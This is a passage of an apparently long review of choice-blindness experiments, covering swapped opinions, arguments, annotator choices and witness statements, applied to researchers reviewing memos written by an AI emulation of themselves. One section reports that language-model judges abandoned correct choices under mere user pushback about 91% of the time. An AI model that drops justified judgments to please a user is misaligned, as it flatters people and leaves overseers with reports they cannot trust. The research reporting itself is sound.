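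Participants corrected 134 of the 277 altered answers (48.4%). About a third of participants (32%) corrected neither of their two altered answers, 40% corrected one, and 28% corrected both. When participants gave their ratings again a few minutes later, they marked almost exactly the same place for unaltered answers and stayed close to their original rating for answers they had corrected. Their ratings for altered answers they had accepted moved towards the false answer, by about 22 mm more than their ratings for corrected answers did. After a week this gap had shrunk to about 13 mm.

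A few minutes after the swap, 73% of the accepted answers had crossed the midline, so that someone who had been for a policy now marked themselves as against it, or the reverse. The same was true of 10% of corrected answers and 11% of unaltered ones. A week later the figures were 41%, 10% and 12%.

As with the faces, leaving out the swaps that people caught probably exaggerates the effect. The tablet chose which answers to alter at random, so all the altered answers, including those people corrected, can be compared fairly with the unaltered ones. The altered answers had moved about 13 mm further than the unaltered ones after a few minutes, but only about 5 mm further after a week. Roughly 26% of the altered answers were then on the other side of the line, against 12% of the unaltered ones. The effect is smaller on this measure, but it was still present six days after a conversation that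 took a few minutes.

A second experiment with 232 people gave very similar results. Participants corrected 50.4% of the 464 altered answers, and accepted ones moved about 21 mm further than corrected ones. Of the accepted answers, 67% had crossed the midline a few minutes later and 47% were across it after a week. The earlier work with faces in Singapore found that the preference shift disappeared within about two weeks, and nobody has tested whether these political shifts last that long.

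### What giving reasons does

Asking people to explain an altered answer seemed to help them notice the swap. In the first experiment, those who had to explain corrected 53.3% of altered answers, against 43.6% for those who only acknowledged them. In the second, the figures were 55.6% and 45.7%. The gap of about ten points was not statistically significant in either experiment alone.

When people accepted a false answer, their opinion moved further if they also explained it. Explaining added about 10 mm to the shift in each of the two experiments. In the pooled data, opinions on accepted answers moved about 20 mm within minutes if people had only acknowledged the answer and about 30 mm if they had also given reasons. A week later, the shifts were about 10 mm and 20 mm.

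The overall effect of explaining is less clear. Across all the altered answers, accepted or corrected, people who gave reasons moved only about 3 mm further than those who didn't, and this could be chance. People who still accept a swap after explaining it may also have the weakest opinions, which would exaggerate the effect of giving reasons. On this evidence, if a lab required its researchers to write a justification for every memo they endorse, they would catch a few more mismatches, and the ones they missed would influence them more.

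In the second experiment, explanations lasted between 36 and 255 seconds, but people who accepted a false answer and talked about it for longer did not shift further. Strandberg suggests that committing to a position aloud matters more than the number of arguments for it. Among people who eventually corrected the false answer, those who had spent longer on it moved further towards it in their later ratings. A reviewer who rejects a memo after defending it for a while may therefore not return entirely to their earlier view.

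This may happen even without deception. In a 1954 experiment, Irving Janis and Bert King had participants argue for predictions, such as how many cinemas would still be open in three years. Those who argued aloud moved closer to the prediction than people who did not. *Exploring the Mechanism of Choice Blindness*, a study of 145 students by Olson, Artenie and colleagues, similarly found that explaining altered answers shifted attitudes even when the students knew the answers were not their own. So an original who argues for an emulation's conclusion just to try it out, knowing it comes from a machine, may still come to agree with it more. This is a reason for reviewers to record their verdict before they discuss the memo.

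### Which opinions resist a swap

Confidence was the clearest sign that someone would correct an altered answer. In the first experiment by Strandberg and colleagues, participants' confidence averaged 70 out of 100 for the answers they later corrected and 56 for those they accepted. Participants were most likely to correct extreme opinions that they held confidently. Confidence in the original answer did not predict how far an opinion later moved.

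General traits were mostly poor predictors of how many swaps people corrected. The second experiment included the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. People tend to say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. People who solved more of these puzzles corrected more swaps, although the same kind of test had not predicted who detected swapped faces in Singapore. Self-reported political involvement made no difference. Left-leaning participants corrected more swaps, but the researchers think this is because more of them held extreme positions.

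In *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a follow-up with 118 people, Strandberg, Hall and colleagues (2019) measured many more possible predictors of correction. These included how important each issue was to participants, how committed they were to their view, their political interest, their enjoyment of hard thinking, and their wish to be consistent. Participants corrected 58.4% of the altered answers; 15 people accepted all three of theirs and 27 corrected all three. Only the extremity of the original answer clearly predicted correction, though the study was small enough to have missed weaker effects. Still, the result is a reason not to assume, when choosing reviewers for an emulation, that people who care about a question or like thinking hard will be better at noticing a wrong answer to it.

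According to Strandberg's thesis, some participants in the Swedish studies were politicians or political commentators, and they too failed to correct swaps. The thesis does not give their number or how often this happened, so it shows only that professional familiarity with politics does not guarantee detection.

The Argentine website's large sample gives a more encouraging result. People detected only about 25% of the swaps on statements they had weak opinions about, but the rate rose by more than 40 points as opinions became stronger. Supporters of the government were hardest to fool about welfare programmes and the distribution of wealth, while opposition voters were hardest to fool about corruption accusations against the government. Rieznik and colleagues conclude that each side has a core of beliefs that is very hard to swap. Their claim that it is almost impossible to trick someone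 who strongly agrees with a statement is too strong, because people in the Swedish moral survey failed to defend 31.4% of their extreme answers.

If researchers also have such a core, an original would be fairly good at noticing when an emulation contradicts a thesis they are known for. They would be much less reliable on the side questions that come up in every long piece of work, such as which assumption to start from or which risk to ignore. An emulation could get many of these wrong before making a mistake that the original would recognise.

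### Ignorance or reconsideration

Accepting a reversed answer could mean two different things. In one of Strandberg's examples, a woman had marked 93% agreement with bringing back a wealth tax. When she saw her mark at 15%, she argued that people who had studied and invested should not be punished for earning more. Perhaps she still favoured the tax and was wrong about her own opinion. Or perhaps she thought about the question again and came to oppose the tax, in which case she was right about her current opinion and wrong only about the one she had held a few minutes earlier.

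The later ratings suggest that people did reconsider, at least for a while. A few minutes after accepting false answers, they filled in paper surveys with blank scales. Nothing on these prompted them to repeat the false answers, yet most of their ratings for those items were on the false side. The follow-up by Strandberg and colleagues offers a hint of how this happens. A rater sorted the reasons people gave for correcting an altered answer. In 36.8% of cases they thought they had misunderstood the question or the scale, in 33.9% they blamed the tablet, and in 29.2% they said they had changed their minds. People in the last group were wrong about their earlier answer, but their opinion had not changed. People can therefore forget what they answered and still hold the same opinion, so knowing what you think and remembering what you said are separate abilities.

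Strandberg's explanation builds on Daryl Bem's theory of self-perception, that people work out their attitudes partly by observing what they have said and done. A strong inner sense of an opinion outweighs a mark on a scale, but people whose inner sense is weak treat the mark as evidence of what their opinion must have been. Strandberg also told PsyPost, for its article *Experimentally manipulated changes to political attitude can last over time* (2018), that part of holding an attitude may be the ability to remember having stated it. On this view, people form the opinion when someone asks, partly from the false answer, rather than incorrectly recalling a stored one.

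However, "reconsideration" may be too generous a word. Participants received no new information about taxes or surveillance. Only their belief about what they had said had changed, and this pushed them towards whichever side the experimenter had picked. By the following week, more than half of the accepted answers were back on their original side, which would be odd if good arguments had persuaded people.

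The Argentine data also suggest that people partly keep their original opinion after a swap. The website asked people how confident they were in each answer it showed them. Among the 816 people who detected neither of their two swaps, 60% were less confident in both altered answers than in both unaltered ones. If the swaps had not affected confidence, about one person in six would show this pattern. Confidence in undetected false answers averaged 74 out of 100, compared with 80 for genuine answers that were equally moderate. Rieznik and colleagues attribute this to a part of the mind that unconsciously monitors our own explanations. A simpler explanation is that people still held their old opinion, so the false answer felt slightly wrong, but not wrong enough to reject.

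Hall and colleagues consider whether only opinions that survive a swap should count as real. They are reluctant to accept this, because they had picked the most visible moral issues in Sweden and would have to conclude that half the population had no articulated view on them. They prefer to see the results as a sign that people are more open to other positions than their answers suggest. This openness may be good in a voter, but it is a problem when someone has to say whether a piece of work matches their own thinking, because the work can change that thinking.

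When an emulation is reviewed, both readings lead to false acceptance, but they differ in what colleagues can learn from the original's signature. If Ana has reconsidered, her endorsement at least reflects what she now thinks, which may even be an improvement, whereas if she is wrong about her own opinion, it doesn't reflect even that. One way to find out which reading is right is to ask her the same question a week or more later, without showing her the memo, and see whether she returns to her earlier answer.

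The survey participants had one advantage over Ana, which is that they had to come up with arguments for the false answer themselves. Some began to defend it, then changed their minds and corrected it. An emulation's memo already contains its arguments, so Ana can accept the conclusion without discovering that she has no reasons of her own for it.

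## Swapped arguments and texts

A memo comes with its arguments already written, so reviewing it depends on abilities such as recognising your own arguments and carefully checking an argument when you already like its conclusion. The opinion surveys hardly tested these abilities. Few experiments have used written arguments, and the one closest to a researcher's task reverses the usual deception by leading people to believe that their own work came from someone else.

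### An argument returned as a stranger's

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested whether people are more critical of others' arguments than of their own. They paid 237 people in the United States to solve five short logic problems online and write down a reason for each answer.

One of the problems appears in Mercier (2019), *Argumentation and human reason*, the slides of a talk by a member of the team. A fruit and vegetable shop sells apples, among other things, and none of the apples are organic. What can you conclude for sure about whether the shop's fruits are organic? The choices are that all of them are, that none are, that some are, that some are not, or that you can't tell anything for sure. The right answer is that some fruits are not organic, because apples are fruits, which the problem doesn't state. The last choice is tempting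 because you know nothing about the other fruits.

Immediately afterwards, the participants saw all five problems again. Each came with a reminder of their answer and a different answer with an argument for it, supposedly from another participant. They could then change their minds. For four of the problems, the reminder was true and the researchers had written the other person's argument. Participants who had been wrong saw an argument for the right answer, and those who had been right saw one for the most common wrong answer.

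The remaining problem, always the fourth, was the swap trial. Suppose a participant had correctly answered that some fruits are not organic. The screen now showed "you can't tell" as their answer and "some fruits are not organic" as someone else's. Below this, presented as the other person's, was the argument the participant had typed a few minutes earlier. Participants who had answered wrongly saw the right answer as their own and their wrong answer as the other person's.

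At the end, the researchers described the trick and asked the 237 participants whether they had noticed it. Of these, 53% said yes, but only 32% of those who said yes could identify which of the five problems had changed, and a random guess would be right 20% of the time. The true detection rate is therefore uncertain. It could be as low as 17%, the share of all participants who said they had noticed and also picked the right problem. The researchers sensibly excluded everyone who claimed to have noticed, so the 108 people left in the analysis almost certainly believed they were reading a stranger's argument.

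More than half of them rejected it and kept the false answer. They judged their own arguments better than when they had written them, since they rejected the bad ones more often than the good ones.

A second experiment, with 174 people, tested whether this benefit came only from seeing a problem twice. Participants first gave a quick answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change the answer. About 86% kept it. Participants changed 13% of their right answers and 17% of their wrong ones, so writing an argument hardly helped them find their errors. They then saw the same arguments presented as a stranger's, and the results were almost the same as in the first experiment.

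| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 237 | 174 |
| Said they had noticed the swap | 53% | 46% |
| Said so, among people who had answered correctly | 64% | 61% |
| Said so, among people who had answered wrongly | 41% | 30% |
| Rejected their own argument, among people who had not noticed | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when it supported a wrong answer | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected it when it supported the right answer | 41% | 43% |

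The second experiment also tested whether people kept quiet about the trick for fear of losing their payment. The researchers promised half of them payment whatever they said, but this made no clear difference (48% said they had noticed the trick, against 44% of the rest).

For a reviewer, the most worrying participants are those in the last row. They had solved the problem and written a sound argument, but within minutes they were defending a wrong answer against that argument because a screen had shown the wrong answer as theirs. They make up about 15% of those who initially answered correctly in the first experiment, and about 17% in the second. The rest either noticed the trick or recognised that their own argument was right, even though they thought it was someone else's.

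A natural explanation for the higher detection rate among people who had answered correctly is that they didn't need to remember what they had typed. If you understand why some of the fruits can't be organic, you know you would not have said "you can't tell". Someone who guessed can rely only on memory. A researcher would have the same advantage with a memo about a question they understand well, but not with one about a question they have never worked out.

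The blogger Neuroskeptic (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a post named after the study, suggested that those who missed the swap may simply not have been paying much attention, since the people who spotted it tended to do well on the problems. This may well be true of some of them. However, someone skimming the page would keep the answer on the screen however good the argument against it was, whereas these participants rejected bad arguments about 25 points more often than good ones.

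This still doesn't prove that they weighed the arguments. When their own argument was bad, the answer the screen credited to them was always right, so they could have ignored the argument and picked whichever answer looked better on a second look. The second experiment makes this less likely, since looking again while writing an argument didn't improve answers. But people may rethink a problem properly only when somebody seems to contradict them.

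### Agreement or authorship

The experiments can't establish that people judge their own arguments less critically because they wrote them, since the researchers changed two things at once. When participants wrote an argument, they agreed with its conclusion. When they saw it again, they believed that a stranger had written it and that they had given a different answer themselves.

Trouche and colleagues prefer the explanation that people check an argument superficially when they agree with its conclusion, whoever wrote it, and carefully when they disagree. They cite a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, in which participants were more likely to accept arguments whose conclusions they agreed with, and worse at telling valid ones from invalid ones. Authorship would then matter only because people normally agree with themselves. To separate the effects of authorship and agreement,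 researchers would have to present people's own arguments as a stranger's without changing their answers, so that they still agreed with the conclusions.

The two accounts lead to different advice for a review. If authorship makes people careless, the lab can tell Ana that an unnamed colleague wrote the emulation's memo, and she will read it more critically. If agreement makes them careless, changing the label will do little, because she will usually like the memo's conclusions. She would then be least careful with memos that reach her usual view through reasoning she would never use, although a review should catch faulty reasoning.

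Some evidence suggests that authorship has an effect of its own. Aiden Gregg and colleagues told people a theory about which of two imaginary alien species preyed on the other. The text described the theory as the participant's own for some people and as somebody else's for others. Everyone then read several pieces of evidence and rated after each one how likely the theory was to be true. People rated it higher when the text called it theirs, although they had not come up with it and had no earlier opinion about these aliens. Improbable Research's *Introducing the SPOT effect* (2016) gives the difference as 0.23 to 0.34 standard deviations, which the researchers classed as small.

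A small bias of this kind could matter more in a review than it did in the laboratory. It would favour acceptance in every memo, and the label would be more plausible because a system trained on ten years of Ana's writing would have produced the memo as a prediction of her view. The bias might also be weaker, because Ana has opinions about her field, whereas the laboratory participants had none about the aliens.

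### Annotators and the replies they rejected

The arguments in the logic experiments were about a sentence long. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) used longer texts written by AI systems. The setting was reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots in which annotators read two replies to the same message and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a program that predicts which reply people would prefer, and then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

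Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each compared 20 pairs of replies, 50 to 500 characters long, from a public dataset. For 10 of the pairs, Wu then showed participants one reply on a new page, labeled as the one they had chosen as better, and asked them to explain the choice in writing. On four of those 10 pages, the reply was the one they had rejected.

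Annotators objected on 18 of the 200 swap trials (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected. Wu then had AI raters who didn't know which explanations had counted as detections compare each explanation with both replies.

| What the explanation referred to | Swap trials | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | The annotator said this was not the reply they had chosen |
| The reply they had really chosen | 69 | Praise for detail about what Columbus wanted, which only the chosen reply gave |
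| The reply on the page | 42 | Praise for a clear list of steps, which only the rejected reply contained |
| Neither, because it was too vague | 71 | "Good response. I like it" |

In one of the 42, the question was why people call Lucifer the morning star. The annotator had chosen a reply that explained the name through the planet Venus, which shines in the morning sky. The page showed the other reply, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The annotator called this second reply specific and accurate, and cited the claim about brightness. The reply hardly answers the question, and it wrongly implies that the sun is visible at night.

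Wu takes the 69 explanations that fitted the original choice as a sign that some part of the annotator's mind had registered the swap. A simpler reading is that these annotators did not reread the page. It appeared less than a second after they had picked a reply, so they had no reason to check that it showed the same one, and they explained their choice from memory. Most people in the pension study did the same with their funds. Of the 111 explanations specific enough to trace, 38% fitted the reply on the page, so annotators who gave concrete reasons were more often describing the text they remembered.

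A colleague who compared Ana's reasons with the memo would catch this mistake, and the comparison could be quick. Wu's raters found a clear match with one reply or the other in more than half the cases.

The 9% figure is probably a poor guide to how often a researcher would miss a mismatch. The annotators had not written either reply, and many of their choices were close calls. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. People who barely prefer one reply are unlikely to remember which one they chose.

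The annotators also weren't invited to object, and could do so only by writing a complaint in a box that asked for reasons. Participants in the Swedish tablet surveys, by contrast, had a button for changing an answer and corrected about half of the altered ones. Wu counted an explanation as a detection only if it said outright that the reply was not the chosen one, so criticism of the reply's quality didn't count. After the experiment, 40% of the annotators showed some awareness of the swaps. Nine people described the trick in the final questionnaire without having objected to any of their four swaps, so not everyone who stayed silent was unaware of them.

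The page also hid the other reply, while professional annotation software often keeps both in view. Wu hid it to make the trick work. An annotator who could see both replies could notice the swap just by remembering whether they had picked the left or the right.

One part of a real review would closely resemble this experiment. Ana may approve a memo on Monday, and the emulation may then revise it to answer a colleague's objection. On Friday she sees the new version under a heading that marks it as approved by her. Nobody has set out to deceive her, but she is in the same position as the annotators on swap trials, who rarely objected.

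### AI judges and corrupted labels

If people are poor at noticing such changes, developers may want AI systems to check for them. Wu ran a similar test on 15 language models from eight companies, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each model chose between two replies and gave its reasons. Wu then told it, matter-of-factly, that it had chosen the other reply and asked it to elaborate. These are older models, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones.

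Nine of the 15 models accepted the false credit in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. Unlike the human annotators, the models could look back at their earlier choice and reasons, which were still in the conversation. Wu repeated the test with the reasons removed, leaving only the letter of the chosen reply. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted 51.7% of the false credits, up from 1.5%.

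Wu concludes that the models catch false attributions by matching text rather than by knowing what they prefer. This fits only some of the models. Of the 15, only four got clearly worse without their reasons, one got better, and six were still almost perfect. In any case, we would want a checker to compare claims against a record wherever one exists.

The models were much more likely to give way under pressure. In another version of the test, the message correctly stated which reply a model had chosen, but added that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider. Wu had usable results for 13 models, and the median model gave way 91.4% of the time. Suppose a lab uses an AI system to flag memos that don't fit Ana's published views. If models still behave like this, the system will correct a clerical error about what she wrote, but it may withdraw a justified warning as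 soon as she says the memo looks fine to her.

Wu also tested how mistaken choices affect a model trained on them by randomly swapping "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the dataset's 160,800 training pairs. Mislabelling about a sixth of the pairs halved the gap between a small reward model's scores for the better and worse replies. Halving the gap for a larger model took about a third. The usual accuracy test measures only whether the model ranks the better reply higher, and the small model's accuracy fell by just 4.5 points with 30% of the labels wrong. Mislabelling the 30% of pairs that were closest calls almost destroyed the signal, and people probably miss swaps most often on these pairs. Nobody swaps the labels in ordinary annotation, so this does not show that real datasets are that bad, only that a standard check would miss the problem if they were. A lab that trained its next emulation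 on Ana's endorsements would run a similar risk, because her false acceptances would probably be concentrated on memos that nearly match her view.

### Altered testimony

The annotators were explaining their preference for machine-written text. Witness statements are closer to a researcher's own work because witnesses describe what they themselves saw. Psychologists have altered these statements in much the same way.

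In *Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory*, a thesis supervised by the memory researcher Elizabeth Loftus, Cochran (2015) showed students a three-minute slideshow in which someone steals a woman's wallet. The students answered ten questions about details such as the thief's height and jacket colour on 15-point scales. About 15 minutes later they saw their answers again, with three of them moved by four points. Follow-up questions made them think about each detail, for example by asking the brand of the jacket. After another delay they answered the original questions again.

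On the altered questions, the 165 students' answers moved by about one point towards the false ones, and 81.5% of the changes were in the false direction. The unaltered answers showed no overall drift. When Cochran asked whether anything had seemed odd, only seven students mentioned anything close to the real trick. The figure rises to 36% if it includes everyone who found something odd or picked the study's true purpose from a list of four, so the experiment doesn't establish how many noticed.

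Cochran told half of the students that the answers on the screen were another participant's. Everyone saw the same kind of altered account and only its supposed author differed, a comparison missing from the logic experiments. The false answers were no more persuasive when they were presented as the students' own. On a measure that ignored the direction of change, students' answers changed more when the false answers were attributed to someone else, but on a measure that took account of direction, the attribution made no difference. Cochran suggests that some students who were shown the false answers as their own may have realised that they weren't, which would have protected them.

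However, seven of the stranger's ten answers were exactly what the student had said, and one participant remarked on how closely the other person's answers matched their own. That much agreement makes it easy to believe the stranger on the remaining three. Similarly, even if Ana never forgets that a machine emulation wrote the memo, its agreement with her on everything she can check gives her a reason to trust it on the rest.

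Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues (2018), in *(Choice) Blind Justice*, describe another experiment, which they had published two years earlier along with a version of the slideshow study. Participants watched a man steal a stereo from a car and picked him out of six photographs. The researchers then showed some of them a different man from the same six, presented him as their choice, and asked them to explain how they had made it. Over half did not notice the swap. When everyone saw the six photographs again, 54% of those who had missed the swap chose someone new, compared with 13% of those who had noticed. The researchers called this effect memory blindness.

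As with the faces and the political opinions, part of that gap must come from weak initial choices. *Self-delivered misinformation* (Stille, Norin and Sikström, 2017) also reports that 57% of those who changed their choice switched to the man falsely presented as their original choice. So about three in ten of the people who missed the swap switched to that man.

Stille and colleagues altered witnesses' written answers. Fifty-four people in Lund watched a film of a kidnapping and marked a line to show how far they agreed with each of 20 statements about it. While a colleague kept the participant busy, an experimenter used peel-off stickers to move three of the marks by an average of more than half the length of the line. Participants then discussed their answers and said what they remembered. They accepted 39% of the altered answers, and 72% of them accepted at least one. Only eight people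 said that something had happened to their answers. The others who objected apologised for misreading the statement or marking the wrong end of the line.

Participants who rejected an altered answer could mark the line again, but even these corrections were slightly off. In 64% of cases, the new mark lay closer to the false answer than the original mark had, and the average error was about 8 mm on a 96 mm line. Similarly, if Ana sends a memo back with changes, the corrected version may differ slightly from what she would have written without seeing the draft.

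When participants accepted a false answer, their answer on that point in a second questionnaire moved towards the false version 68% of the time. They changed only 19% of their answers on unaltered points. The second questionnaire followed immediately, so some people may just have been trying to stay consistent with what they had told the experimenter.

The researchers had to drop two statements from the main analysis because they could be reinterpreted. One was that the older man jumps into the car and drives away. A participant who had disagreed with it, and who now seemed undecided, explained that they had only meant that he jumps in, not that he drives. The participant had kept their memory of the film and changed the meaning of the sentence. Researchers constantly reinterpret one another's work this way, usually as a courtesy. If Ana reads an emulation's memo the same way, she may endorse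 a claim she would reject if somebody spelled out its ordinary meaning.

A real case shows how a written record can do this outside the laboratory. Cochran and colleagues describe Sheryl Hilde, who was shot in Oregon in 2003 in an attack that killed her husband. While she was sedated in hospital, police asked her leading questions, and her answers pointed to a man she had seen at the campsite. She twice failed to pick the suspect, Samuel Lawson, out of a line-up. She later had no memory of the hospital interview, but after reviewing her answers she came to believe that the man was the killer, and at the trial she said she had always known it. In 2014 the prosecution dropped the charges. Her injuries, the sedation and the leading questions could each have distorted her memory, so the written answers were at most one cause among several. But the record attributed to her a conclusion that other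 people had steered her towards and that she could not remember reaching.

### Delay

Results on witnesses vary more than those on faces or jam, and the time between the choice and the swap seems to matter. In a field study by Anna Sagana and colleagues, passers-by in a city centre talked to two people and then tried to pick them out from photographs. According to *This is the person you selected* (2014), a later paper from the same group, 68.3% did not object at once when the experimenter showed the wrong photograph for the second person, and 39.8% still had not noticed by the end. Those who had identified the person correctly were more likely to say afterwards that they had noticed the swap, much like the people who had solved the logic problem.

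The group's experiments with filmed crimes had different results. Stille and colleagues report that at most 6% of participants missed the swaps, and that only two of the 37 people who came back a day later had changed their choice, neither to the false face. In another line-up experiment, participants saw their supposed choices 48 hours after choosing. They objected to 32% of the swaps immediately, reported another 29% afterwards, and missed the remaining 39%.

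A study by Cochran and colleagues supports the idea that delay matters. Participants said how often they had done things like shoplifting or cheating in an exam, and the experimenters changed two answers, for example from "never" to "sometimes". Participants missed about 15% of the changes when they discussed their answers in the same session, and 36% when they discussed them a week later. They could presumably remember their past as well after a week as before, but their memory of their answers had faded.

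This is awkward for questions that Ana thought about years ago but never wrote up, and researchers consider far more questions than they write up. She would vaguely remember thinking about the subject, which might make the memo feel familiar without helping her notice that it is wrong.

### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have replaced an argument that a participant wrote with a different one and returned it as the participant's own. Trouche and colleagues presented participants' own arguments as someone else's, Wu swapped texts that the participants had not written, and the studies of witnesses changed a photograph or a mark on a scale. Such an experiment would most closely resemble a person reading a memo written by their emulation.

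Memory research gives reasons to expect that authors would notice a swapped text and reasons to expect that they would miss it. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reviews evidence that people generally recognise things they have produced better than things they have only read or heard, which should help authors spot a replacement. But when a person's own material closely resembles somebody else's, having produced some of it can make it harder to remember who produced which part. People in brainstorming sessions, for example, sometimes claim others' ideas without realising it. People also overestimate how well they can tell where a text came from, especially when they rely on quirks of style.

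An emulation would remove most of the remaining clues, because it copies the original's style and favourite examples. *The AI Memory Gap* concerns people who misremember what they created with AI and what they created without it, which can happen without an experimenter switching anything. A researcher who exchanges drafts with an emulation for a year could similarly lose track, and might then cite one of its arguments as something they worked out long ago.

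Psychologists could run the missing experiment by asking researchers to write a page defending a view in their field, then returning the page a few weeks later with a change. A reversed conclusion would be easier to detect, because anyone who still understood the subject could see that the page was wrong without remembering what they had written. It would be harder to notice that one step of the argument had been replaced if the conclusion stayed the same. Participants could not detect that change by working out the answer again, since the page would still give the answer they expected, and readers who agree with a conclusion tend not to look closely at the argument for it.

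## Why people do not object

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers could rely only on what participants told them. Someone who praised the wrong face may have missed the swap or kept quiet about it. They may also have forgotten their own choice, trusted the experimenter more than their memory, or decided that the other face would do just as well. An original might sign an emulation's memo for any of these reasons.

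Researchers began to disagree about the explanation soon after the effect was first reported. *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) presented swap trials as a continuation of work by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people have little access to the mental processes behind their own behaviour. In a commentary on that article, Moore and Haggard suggested that participants might notice a swap but not object. If so, the experiments are better evidence about politeness than about self-knowledge.

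### Noticing and keeping quiet

Grassi and colleagues designed two experiments to detect participants who notice a swap but say nothing. In the first, they showed 41 people pairs of colour photographs and asked which had scored higher in a photography contest. On 8 of the 30 trials, the computer then displayed the other photograph as the participant's choice. The picture stayed on the screen for five seconds before the participant had to explain the choice, so nobody had to rush. The researchers used no sleight of hand, which could have made a swap seem impossible.

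Participants objected at once to 185 of the 328 swaps (56.4%). On the sheet they saw afterwards, they picked out 84% of the swapped pairs and wrongly picked 3% of the others. Together, the objections and the later picks covered 92.1% of the swaps. At the first swap, 10 of the 41 people objected, but 31 later picked out that pair.

Ten people never objected, yet they did as well on the sheet as everyone else. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had come up with reasons for choosing those pictures. If they knew the pictures were wrong, they were not confabulating.

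Thirteen people who had objected to some swaps explained why they had let others pass. Eleven had thought they pressed the wrong key, and seven had suspected a fault in the experiment. One participant told the experimenter at the sixth swap that some earlier pictures had seemed wrong too, but that this time they were very sure. People like this were checking their choices properly, but before objecting they waited until they had enough evidence to know whether to blame themselves or the computer.

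Grassi and colleagues accept that some of these people may have realized a picture had been wrong only when they saw the sheet. However, before the researchers mentioned the swaps, they asked participants whether they had noticed anything special, and 30 of the 41 mentioned the changed pictures. A similar question in the 2005 face experiment had revealed only one such case.

The second experiment used grey portraits of women with neutral expressions, much like those in the original studies. The 23 participants objected at once to 59.8% of the 184 swaps. They later picked out 29% of the swaps they had let pass, which raised the total only to 71.7%. In the experiment with colour photographs, participants later picked out 83% of the swaps they had let pass.

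The low figure partly reflects how hard it is to remember unfamiliar faces. Participants picked out only 53% of the swaps they had objected to aloud, so the test missed about half of those they had certainly noticed. They also wrongly picked about 9% of the unswapped pairs. If people who noticed silently remembered as well as those who spoke up, these rates imply that participants had noticed a little under half of the swaps they let pass.

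Grassi and colleagues pool the two experiments and estimate that 65.5% of the unreported swaps were covert detections. That figure fits neither experiment well, and it would have been different if they had tested more people with faces and fewer with photographs. It is safer to conclude that more people notice a swap than report it, and that the size of the gap depends heavily on how memorable the material is.

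The same difficulty arises in research on inattentional blindness, in which people absorbed in a task fail to report something obvious in front of them. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, people who said they had not noticed anything unusual could still do better than chance at choosing the object's colour or location from a list. They were cautious about claiming to have noticed something, so their answers overstated their blindness.

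### Two readings of a wide pupil

The pupil measurements avoid this problem because they don't depend on what people say. Grassi and colleagues found that participants' pupils widened more on swap trials than on ordinary ones, with no difference between swaps that people reported immediately and those they did not report. A simple rule based only on pupil size distinguished swap trials from ordinary ones about 66% of the time with photographs and 61% with faces, but it did no better than chance at distinguishing reported swaps from unreported ones.

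Researchers at Lund had earlier obtained a similar result and interpreted it differently. In an experiment reported in *Observing and influencing preferences in real time* (Pärnamets, 2015), 76 people chose between faces on a screen, with swaps on 8 of 36 trials. They then either picked the facial feature that had mattered most to them or indicated that they preferred the other face. They indicated this on 59% of the swaps. On those trials, they responded faster, their pupils were wider, and they looked less at the face and more at the list of options than when they accepted a swap. Pärnamets argued that these differences help to rule out that participants merely go along with the experimenter.

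A 2023 paper by Pärnamets and colleagues, which appears to report the same experiment, also compared accepted swaps with ordinary trials. According to Grassi and colleagues, participants' pupils widened on accepted swaps too, though less than on rejected ones. Participants also took longer to respond and felt less confident. The Lund researchers concluded that people made more mental effort without being aware of the swap.

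An intermediate pupil size could come from mild unease on every accepted swap, or from averaging swaps that people clearly noticed with others they missed completely. Grassi and colleagues favour the second explanation, and point out that the Lund experiment had no memory test that could separate the two groups of trials. However, their failure to find a difference between reported and unreported swaps is weak evidence, because some of their comparisons included very few people. Only 11 participants in the first experiment supplied usable pupil data from swaps they neither reported nor identified, for a total of 16 trials.

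In the second experiment, participants' pupils widened even for swapped faces that they neither objected to nor picked out later. They may have noticed these swaps and then forgotten them, or their pupils may have responded to a mismatch that never reached awareness. The widening makes it unlikely that people process a swapped picture exactly like their own choice, but it doesn't show that they know the picture was swapped.

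### When people are free to object

The Lund group does not seem to have published a reply to Grassi and colleagues, but some of its other work bears on the dispute. Vogel and colleagues argue that politeness can't explain choice blindness, because people who score highly on questionnaires about wanting to look good or to comply with others do not miss more swaps. Grassi and colleagues describe these results as mixed. Even consistent results would be only weak evidence against the politeness explanation, because if almost everyone is reluctant to question an experimenter, differences in personality will predict very little.

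The experiment by Vogel and colleagues offers better evidence. Its 80 participants could reject a face by pressing a button that read "I actually prefer the other face", yet they accepted 77% of the swaps. On other trials, the computer made the mouse cursor swerve to the unwanted face as they were selecting the one they liked. They accepted only 27% of these faces, so they were not generally unwilling to press the button. But a swerving cursor also gave them something obvious to blame, which a swapped face did not.

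*The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* (Vogel, 2024) reports that people continue to miss swaps even when told to look for them. In 2005, Johansson and colleagues had expected most people to spot the swaps immediately under those conditions. People asked to report swaps have no social reason to hide them, so at least some choice blindness is a real failure to notice.

Vogel's explanation has two stages, and Grassi and colleagues divide the process in much the same way. People first have to notice a mismatch between what they chose and what they see, and then decide what caused it. The two research groups disagree mostly about how often people fail to notice the mismatch.

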